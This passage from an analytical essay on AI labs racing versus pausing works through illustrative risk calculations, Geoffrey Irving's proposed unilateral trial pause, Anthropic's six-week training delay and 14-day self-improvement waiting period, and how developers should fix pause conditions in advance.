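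Calvin's list supports the opposite conclusion. It includes an in-house chip design team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on faster AI research, and the fact that Claude now leads 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei answers that these are ordinary business and predate his call for pacing in September. That may clear Anthropic of hypocrisy, but it doesn't reduce the effect on the race. Rivals respond to a better model whether or not it came from ordinary business, and Anthropic can use the computing power long after signing the deals.

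Nobody can observe how the race would have gone without Anthropic, so any estimate of how much Anthropic has accelerated it is partly a guess. Suppose a developer's presence makes dangerous AI arrive six months earlier, and each month of preparation would have lowered the risk from the rival's AI by half a percentage point. The acceleration then adds 3 points to that risk, which might raise it from 30% to 33%.

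Speed can occasionally help. Carlsmith worries about "overhangs", in which progress builds up during a period of restraint and then harms a society that hasn't adapted to it. A developer that releases models steadily gives people more chances to adapt. This is a reason to avoid a long pause followed by a sudden jump, but it gives developers little reason to go faster than they do today.

The analogies that Alexander and Ben Pace exchanged partly reflect a disagreement about how much harm a careful participant adds. Pace quotes Alexander as saying that he hates Twitter but stays on it because bad people would dominate the public square if the good ones left. One more reasonable user does not make Twitter much worse. In reply, Pace imagines a social media platform so addictive that its users are dying. Another group builds an equally deadly competitor, planning to make it safe once everyone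 has joined. Even if the founders were sincere, their platform would kill people before they could carry out the plan. A developer that speeds up the AI race is more like those founders than like someone who stays on Twitter.

### Whether it will slow down in time

A careful developer needs time, and Carlsmith argues that this would be true even if AI systems did most of the alignment research. He says that people who admit that human survival might depend on significant restraint, but still reject it, have in effect decided that "our plan is to die". Alexander's fallback can avoid that outcome, but only if the leading companies actually stop.

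Anthropic's current training delay is some evidence that it would pause, but its policy no longer promises a unilateral pause. Amodei defends that change as necessary for flexibility. A company that keeps the option to continue gives others less reason to believe it will stop.

A developer also has to estimate its lead over its rival. Suppose it estimates its lead at four months, but the true lead is equally likely to be two, four or six months. If it pauses for four months, there is a one-in-three chance that the rival overtakes it before the pause ends. To be sure of not being overtaken, it can pause for only two months, half its estimated lead. Waiting until the last possible moment therefore requires better information than any developer is likely to have.

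Vitalik Buterin objects to the plan even if the companies carry it out. In the 2010s Alexander praised methods that work better for people who are right, such as reasoned debate, and contrasted them with violence, which works equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks racing ahead in order to pause later is the exact opposite of that ideal, because a large lead in AI is just as useful to a company that is wrong about its own virtue. He also believes AI circles in the San Francisco Bay Area have moved from seeking large coalitions to relying on small ones. He has only "medium confidence" in his overall argument.

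Until the pause begins, a company following Alexander's plan also looks much like one that does not intend to pause. Its rivals may speed up in response, and employees who joined because of the promised pause may be unable to tell whether it will happen.

In the reply that Pace quotes, Alexander accepts that the safety-minded companies might fail to agree on a pause, and stresses that a mutual pause is still his first choice. This is a good answer to the charge that he prefers racing, but it gives no reason to trust a particular company to stop.

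The legislation that Amodei proposes could bind Anthropic to speed limits even if the company changed its mind. The argument would then no longer depend on one company's willingness to slow down alone.

### Comparing the risks

The premises can be turned into a rough comparison between continuing and pausing. Suppose that the first powerful system decides what happens to everyone, and let *q* be the committed developer's chance of building it. If the developer continues, the total risk is:

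*q* × its own risk + (1 − *q*) × the rival's risk in the hotter race

If the developer pauses, either the rival pauses too or it builds the system in a slower race. If a joint pause is completely safe, the total risk is:

The rival's risk in the slower race × (1 − the chance that the pause spreads)

Suppose the committed developer has a 60% chance of being first if it continues, and its system carries a 10% risk. The rival's system carries a 30% risk if the developer pauses and a 33% risk if it continues, because continuing intensifies the race. The overall risk from continuing is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 33% = 19.2%. The risk from pausing is 30% if nobody follows. Assuming there is no risk if the pause spreads, pausing is safer than continuing when the chance of it spreading is above 36%.

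The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Risk if the developer continues | Pausing is better if its chance of spreading exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 19.2% | 36% |
| **Developer's own risk is 20%** | 25.2% | 16% |
| **Developer's own risk is 30%** | 31.2% | Pausing is better even if nobody follows |
| **Developer has a 30% chance of being first** | 26.1% | 13% |
| **Developer does not speed up the race** | 18.0% | 40% |
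| **Hotter race raises the rival's risk to 45%** | 24.0% | 20% |
| **Developer's influence cuts the rival's risk in the hotter race to 25%** | 16.0% | 47% |
| **Joint pause still carries a 10% risk** | 19.2% | 54% |

A few percentage points of extra danger from a more intense race make little difference to the threshold. The developer's own risk matters much more, since doubling it cuts the threshold from 36% to 16%. This also illustrates Alexander's fear about a mass departure of safety staff. If the departures doubled the company's own risk and left its speed unchanged, the total risk would rise by 6 points. They would be justified only if they reduced the risk by more than that in some other way, perhaps by leading to regulation.

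The developer can't choose its own risk and its chance of being first separately, because testing takes time. Suppose it needs several more months of testing to reduce its own risk from 20% to 10%, and those months would cut its chance of being first from 60% to 30%. The total risk is then 26.1% if it tests and 25.2% if it doesn't. The total falls to 19.2% only if the developer has enough of a lead to finish the tests and still have a 60% chance of being first. Without such a lead, a company that combines the 10% risk from testing with the 60% chance from skipping the tests makes continuing look better than it would be under either plan.

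The case for continuing is also weaker if there may be no known way to make the system safe. In that case the developer's care would not help, but a joint pause would still prevent anyone from building the system. In the harder case described earlier, the careful developer's risk was 30% and the rival's was 50%. If the more intense race adds 3 points to the rival's risk, pausing is better whenever the chance that the pause spreads exceeds 22%.

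Two of the simplifying assumptions are especially doubtful. One is that a joint pause is safe. Carlsmith warns that international restraint could concentrate power, give ground to authoritarian regimes or cause a political backlash. If a joint pause still carries a 10% risk, continuing looks considerably better, as the last row of the table shows.

The other assumption, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, is that finishing first removes the danger from the rival, which favours continuing. But the rival may finish its system anyway. If it does, and if the two risks are independent and the developer's system adds no danger when it comes second, continuing is better than pausing alone only if finishing first has at least a 39% chance of stopping the rival's system from causing a catastrophe.

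Someone who thinks it is wrong to build such a system whatever the results will reject the whole comparison. For everyone else, the most disputed inputs are probably the risk the developer itself creates and the chance that a pause would spread. No one has built a superintelligence, so no record exists for calculating that risk. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander believes that calls for unilateral stopping reduce even the chance of a global pause. Mowshowitz thinks that people who leave the labs and raise the alarm obviously help. The evidence from the autumn of 2026 is too limited to settle the question.

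### Self-interest and the estimates

The developer making this comparison stands to gain a great deal by continuing, and small errors in its own favour can change the answer. In this example, it is only slightly too optimistic about four of the five inputs.

| | Accurate estimate | Optimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of being first** | 50% | 60% |
| **Developer's own risk** | 15% | 12% |
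| **Rival's risk in the slower race** | 30% | 30% |
| **Rival's risk in the hotter race** | 35% | 33% |
| **Chance that a pause spreads** | 20% | 15% |
| **Total risk if the developer continues** | 25.0% | 20.4% |
| **Total risk if it pauses** | 24.0% | 25.5% |

Pausing is better by 1 point under accurate estimates, but the optimistic estimates make continuing appear better by about 5 points, even though none of the four errors is large enough to look dishonest.

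Money is an obvious source of such errors, and So8res asks whether it matters morally if a company's leaders earn billions of dollars along the way. People can deceive themselves for other reasons too. Bengio says that for years he played down warnings about AI because he loved his work and could not face the thought that it might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning and says it ended only when he saw from ChatGPT how far the field had come.

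A sincere concern for safety may make the bias worse. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. If a company is sure that the world is safer when it wins, almost anything that helps it win can look like a safety measure. Amodei's list of expensive decisions is some evidence against this, because a company that cared only about profit would probably have made fewer of them. However, most of those decisions let Anthropic keep building, so they show that it will pay for safeguards, which is easier than accepting evidence that it should stop.

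Resignations can bias a company's estimates even if nobody who stays changes their mind. Suppose ten researchers put the risk from their company's future systems at 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 15%, 20%, 20%, 40% and 60%. If the two most worried researchers leave, the average falls from 20% to 12.5%, and the company may conclude that its experts have become less worried. Bengio's call could therefore make the companies' judgements less reliable, although those who leave are free to warn the public.

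Critics of the companies have interests too. Bengio is asking researchers to leave partly because organisations like his need them, and people who have resigned have a reason to believe they were right to leave. An interest on either side doesn't show that an argument is wrong. But the developer's interest matters more in practice, because the developer decides whether to continue and supplies most of the information.

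A cautious developer can reduce the problem by having outsiders estimate its risk and by deciding in advance what evidence would make it stop. According to Mowshowitz, METR has questioned the methods behind an Anthropic risk report while agreeing that the risk was low. Such checks are useful for present models but cannot settle how safely the company would build a superintelligence. Amodei has promised that Anthropic will stop if it becomes persuaded that nobody can build AI safely. If Anthropic named the test results that would persuade it, outsiders could tell whether it was keeping that promise.

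## Pausing alone, for a limited time or on conditions

The comparison between continuing and pausing assumed that a developer that pauses alone never resumes. Less drastically, a developer can pause for a set number of weeks, pause and resume if nobody follows, or promise to pause once others agree. Numerical examples below without a named source are invented.

### Four forms of restraint

| | What it costs | What it signals | How a non-compliant rival can spoil it |
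|---|---|---|---|
| **Stopping for good** | Future models and the income from them | Sincerity, since few companies would fake it | Carries on, and hires the staff |
| **Stopping for a fixed time** | At most that much of its lead | Some willingness to lose ground | Waits for the end date |
| **Stopping, then resuming if others do not follow** | The lead lost during the trial | Readiness to go first, but not to be left behind | Pretends to pause, or keeps promising to join |
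| **Promising to stop once others agree** | Nothing until they agree | Little, because a company that expects a refusal can promise for free | Refuses, or hides its conduct so that nobody can confirm agreement |

Stopping for good sends the clearest signal but gives up all bargaining power. A rival considering a pause gains nothing by joining, because the developer will stay out of the race whatever the rival does. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that precautions such as closer monitoring during training are expensive, and that companies can afford them only with a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, he expects that trailing companies would catch up and that companies would then take more risks. (Mechanize, an AI start-up, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.) His objection applies to any pause long enough for others to catch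 up, but is much weaker against a pause of a few weeks.

OpenAI's two-week halt in August was a pause for a fixed time. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, reports that the company gave security and alignment concerns as its reasons. A halt like this shows rivals that a company will stop to fix its own problem, but not that it would hold back for the sake of a wider pause.

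Hassabis came close to the conditional promise in January, when he said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined. In June, Anthropic also favoured acting together. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), it wanted developers to establish a way to slow down or pause if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage. It warned that a company slowing down alone could make everyone less safe if less cautious developers kept going.

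### Irving's plan

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving published a plan for the third form on 3 November 2026, in reply to Alexander's "Against SURA". It works like this:

1. A frontier company such as OpenAI or Anthropic announces that it has stopped capability research. In the narrow version it stops all frontier training runs. In the broad version it also stops small experiments aimed at making models more capable.
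2. The company decides for itself what counts as capability research, using the teams and projects it already has. It says that it would like to adapt and strengthen this definition with other companies and countries over time.
3. The staff whose work has stopped move to alignment or to products. The company does not simply dismiss them.
4. If the pause does not lead others to pause, training resumes.

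Letting the company write its own definition avoids months of negotiation and disrupts its other work less, but the company could write a loose one, for instance by exempting a training run already under way. Moving staff to alignment partly answers Alexander's fear that stopping unilaterally would break up the safety teams at the most careful companies, and product work keeps some money coming in.

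The last step makes the biggest difference. In the main example of the previous comparison, the total risk was 19.2% if the developer continued, and stopping for good was better only if the chance of the pause spreading was above 36%. Suppose the developer instead tries a short pause. If the pause spreads, there is no risk. If it doesn't, the developer resumes, but its chance of being first has fallen from 60% to 50%. The risk is then 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 33% = 21.5%, slightly higher than if it had never stopped. Trying a short pause therefore lowers the total risk if the chance of the pause spreading is above about 11%.

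A developer that thinks the pause has a 20% chance of spreading should therefore try stopping for a while rather than for good. The trial has to be short, because if it lasted long enough to halve the developer's chance of being first, the threshold would rise from 11% to 26%.

A rival that fakes a pause can do more damage than one that openly refuses, because the developer stays paused while the rival builds the system. If the trial pause has a 20% chance of spreading, it lowers the total risk to 17.2%. Adding a further 20% chance that the rival fakes a pause and the developer believes it raises the total to 18.9%, which removes most of the benefit.

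### Why a conditional promise may be harder to get

Irving does not think campaigners should ask companies to promise to pause if everyone else does. More companies could accept that promise than a promise to pause alone, since a company that is willing to pause alone should also be willing to pause when everyone else does. But to keep the conditional promise, a company has to act on "ambiguous, game-theoretically-informed evidence" about other companies, which he thinks companies seldom do. To pause alone, it only has to give orders to its own teams.

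A company might promise to stop once its three main rivals have stopped. One rival might then shelve a model, another might say it will stop as soon as it finishes its current training run, and the third might announce a pause but not let anyone check. The company's directors would have to decide whether the condition holds, knowing that saying yes would cost them a great deal of money and that there are respectable reasons to say no. To be 90% sure that all three rivals have stopped, they would have to be about 97% sure of each, assuming the three cases are independent. They would also have to guess why the rivals are acting as they are, since each may be waiting to see what the company does.

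I think Irving is right that the conditional promise isn't simply the easier request. It is easier to sign, because the company doesn't have to do anything that day, but it may be harder to get a company to carry out. Irving's own plan also depends on evidence, since the company still has to judge whether others have paused when the trial ends. If nobody can tell, a company with a conditional promise keeps training, while a company following Irving's plan has already stopped, and somebody there has to take responsibility for starting again.

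A unilateral pause also avoids the antitrust risk of exchanging promises with competitors.

### Money, staff and lost ground

A company that stops training still has to pay for its data centres while its rivals' products improve. Under Irving's plan, it can build better products on its existing models, which helps for a while. Keeping its researchers may be harder, because people who joined to train frontier models can do that at a rival, and they take what they know with them.

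A company that pauses alone could also lose investors, who can move their money to another company. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause across the whole industry would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period of low funding and slow progress. In the short run, the argument goes, AI progress depends on growing investment, which depends on momentum, and investors are easily frightened. KatjaGrace (2026), however, in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that an industry-wide pause would last extremely long, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology if it really is so valuable.

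The one recent market reaction doesn't support the fear that investors will punish a developer for pausing. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it disclosed its delay, less than two weeks after they began trading. But one day's price change is weak evidence, and investors may have thought the delay too short to matter.

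A developer that pauses could find it harder to catch up with rivals than to recover lost income, because AI now does part of the work of improving AI. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and ABC News reports that METR's researchers thought help from AI was much of the reason. If the best model is also the most useful for AI research, a rival that overtakes a paused developer may keep widening its lead.

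A participant in *AI pause will likely backfire*, an older online debate, pointed out that progress may partly return to its earlier trend once a pause ends. This would help the company that paused recover some of the progress it lost. It would also weaken the case for pausing, because although powerful AI would arrive later, the last and most important period before its arrival would be shorter.

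The timing of a pause matters because pausing uses up a developer's lead. A developer that is three months ahead and pauses for two has one month left to use later, when its models may be far more dangerous and the time more useful to safety researchers. But a developer that always saves its lead may be overtaken before it has used any of it.

### Sacrifice, weakness or marketing

Rivals have to guess why a company has paused, and a rival that suspects weakness has a reason to speed up. When the heads of the companies called for a slowdown in September, EconoTimes asked in the headline of *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) whether this was "a safety pause or a strategic retreat". Another participant in the older debate argued that a unilateral halt "is not credible without assurances" and mainly helps the least responsible developers.

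A pause is more convincing when it sets the developer back, but outsiders often find it hard to see whether it does. Companies do not train frontier models continuously, so a six-week pause that falls between two training runs may not set the developer back at all. Outsiders can tell only if they know when the next run was supposed to start.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

This question arose as soon as Anthropic disclosed its delay on 30 November. After raising the alignment and security standard it requires for new models, the company moved pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

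*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 staff to safety work, much as Irving recommends. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models too. But Anthropic didn't stop capability research, so the delay falls short of even the narrow version of Irving's plan, which would halt every frontier training run. Anthropic set a fixed minimum time for the delay and didn't tie it to what its rivals do.

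Some readers doubted that the pause was a sacrifice. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would now use the time and computing power for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Others replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick, and that Anthropic would lose trust for very little gain. These are all guesses, but Anthropic's embedded evaluators could settle the matter if they saw the original training schedule and could say publicly whether the pause changed it.

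The second measure is the 14-day wait before a new model may help improve its successors. Amodei presents this as an experiment and a first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. He proposes that the law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially.

### How much time these measures buy

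Using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, Lifland found that the six-week delay postpones milestones by only two or three days, while the 14-day wait postpones them by two to four weeks and a 60- to 90-day wait by two to five months, depending on the milestone. The six-week delay has the least effect because Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better methods while one training run waits, and use them in January. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new model and slows the process by which each model helps to build the next.

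All these figures are very uncertain. The figure for the 14-day wait assumes that Anthropic keeps the practice going for as long as AI is accelerating its own development, although the company has promised only an experiment. For the longer wait, Lifland and his colleagues assume that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which they call generous assumptions. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could weaken such a rule by improving its models in steps too small to trigger it.

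Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 14-day wait delays the arrival of superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delays it by 126. Since both groups rely on one model, their broad agreement is not independent confirmation.

Amodei had hoped in September that pacing would add a year or two. In these results, a 14-day wait produces 2.6 days of delay per day of waiting, and a 60-day wait produces 2.1, for a total of 126 days, or about a third of a year. Even if the ratio stopped falling there, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months.

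A company that waits alone also loses ground to rivals that don't, which may be why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself while proposing 60 to 90 for everyone. Lifland also sees the short wait as useful practice with the technique. If Anthropic learns how to keep a new model away from its own researchers, and how to show outsiders that it has done so, a later law will be easier to write and enforce.

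### Pause first, then negotiate

The sequence that Lifland and his colleagues prefer (pause, seek a deal with China, and resume slowly only if the talks fail) is similar to Irving's plan, but for a country instead of a company. Both plans start by pausing without waiting for anyone's agreement, and both allow for resuming. But Irving's company pauses mainly to see whether others follow, while the AI Futures Project would use the pause to show China that the United States is serious and to open talks. If the talks failed, it would also look for ways to slow China down, whereas Irving's company just resumes training.

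Amodei rejects the initial pause, partly because he thinks developers can build AI safely. The AI Futures Project doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence. If the project is right, an agreement with China is worth a large risk. If Amodei is right that careful work can make the risk from AI very small without such an agreement, a full pause gives up part of the lead for less benefit.

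The United States would have to judge whether the talks had failed from evidence at least as ambiguous as anything a company would face. A government that is bargaining hard looks much like one that never intends to agree, and either could prolong the talks while the United States is paused. If the United States had a seven-month lead and a Chinese developer kept working at the same pace, five months of talks would leave only two months of that lead for slower development afterwards. A published deadline would limit this loss, but a government determined to race would then know exactly how long to keep talking.

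### What to fix in advance

A developer can avoid many of these difficulties by deciding four things before it pauses. The table compares Anthropic's delay with a hypothetical pause of the kind Irving describes.

| | Anthropic's delay | Invented trial pause |
|---|---|---|
| **Length** | At least six weeks, and longer if progress is unsatisfactory | Eight weeks from 1 March, renewable if rivals join |
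| **Evidence for resuming** | The company's satisfaction with its safety progress | By 26 April, fewer than two of three named rivals have let evaluators confirm that they stopped |
| **Who decides** | Anthropic | Evaluators establish the facts, and the board acts on them |
| **What it publishes** | The delay and the reasons for it, on 30 November | The definition of the pause, the planned training schedule and the test for resuming, all before 1 March |

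The length of the pause should depend on the shortest lead the developer might plausibly have over its rivals, since its best estimate may be too high. A fixed end date reassures staff and investors, but it lets a rival wait for the pause to end without joining. A renewable pause gives the rival a reason to join, because the rival's conduct then affects how long the developer stays paused.

A developer can base its decision to resume on evidence about safety or about rivals, and it should say which it is using. Otherwise it could tell the public that the pause is about safety, fail its safety tests, and resume anyway because no rival had paused. If both matter, it could promise to resume only after passing the tests, and to treat a rival's refusal to pause as a reason to shorten other work but not the tests. It should also say what it will do if the evidence about rivals is unclear. In the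 invented pause, the developer resumes unless evaluators can confirm that at least two rivals have stopped. This protects it from a rival that fakes a pause, but the developer cannot distinguish such a rival from an honest one that is unable to admit evaluators in time.

A measurable test is harder to bend than a general judgement. Pachocki suggests that developers promise not to go beyond common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would be good but other forms of pacing would be better. Companies can still game a measurement. They note that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text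 badly, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it is.

The people who decide whether to resume should not be the only ones judging the evidence. A company's leaders know most about its position, but they are also under the most pressure to restart. If outside evaluators report whether the stated test has been met, the leaders can still overrule them, but must do so publicly.

Publishing the plan early matters most when a developer wants to persuade rivals to join the pause. Anthropic disclosed its six-week delay at the end of the month in which pretraining was originally due to begin, so part of the delay may have passed before any rival could respond. That hardly matters for a delay meant to improve the company's own security. A developer that wants others to join has to give them notice and describe what it has stopped in enough detail for them to copy it.
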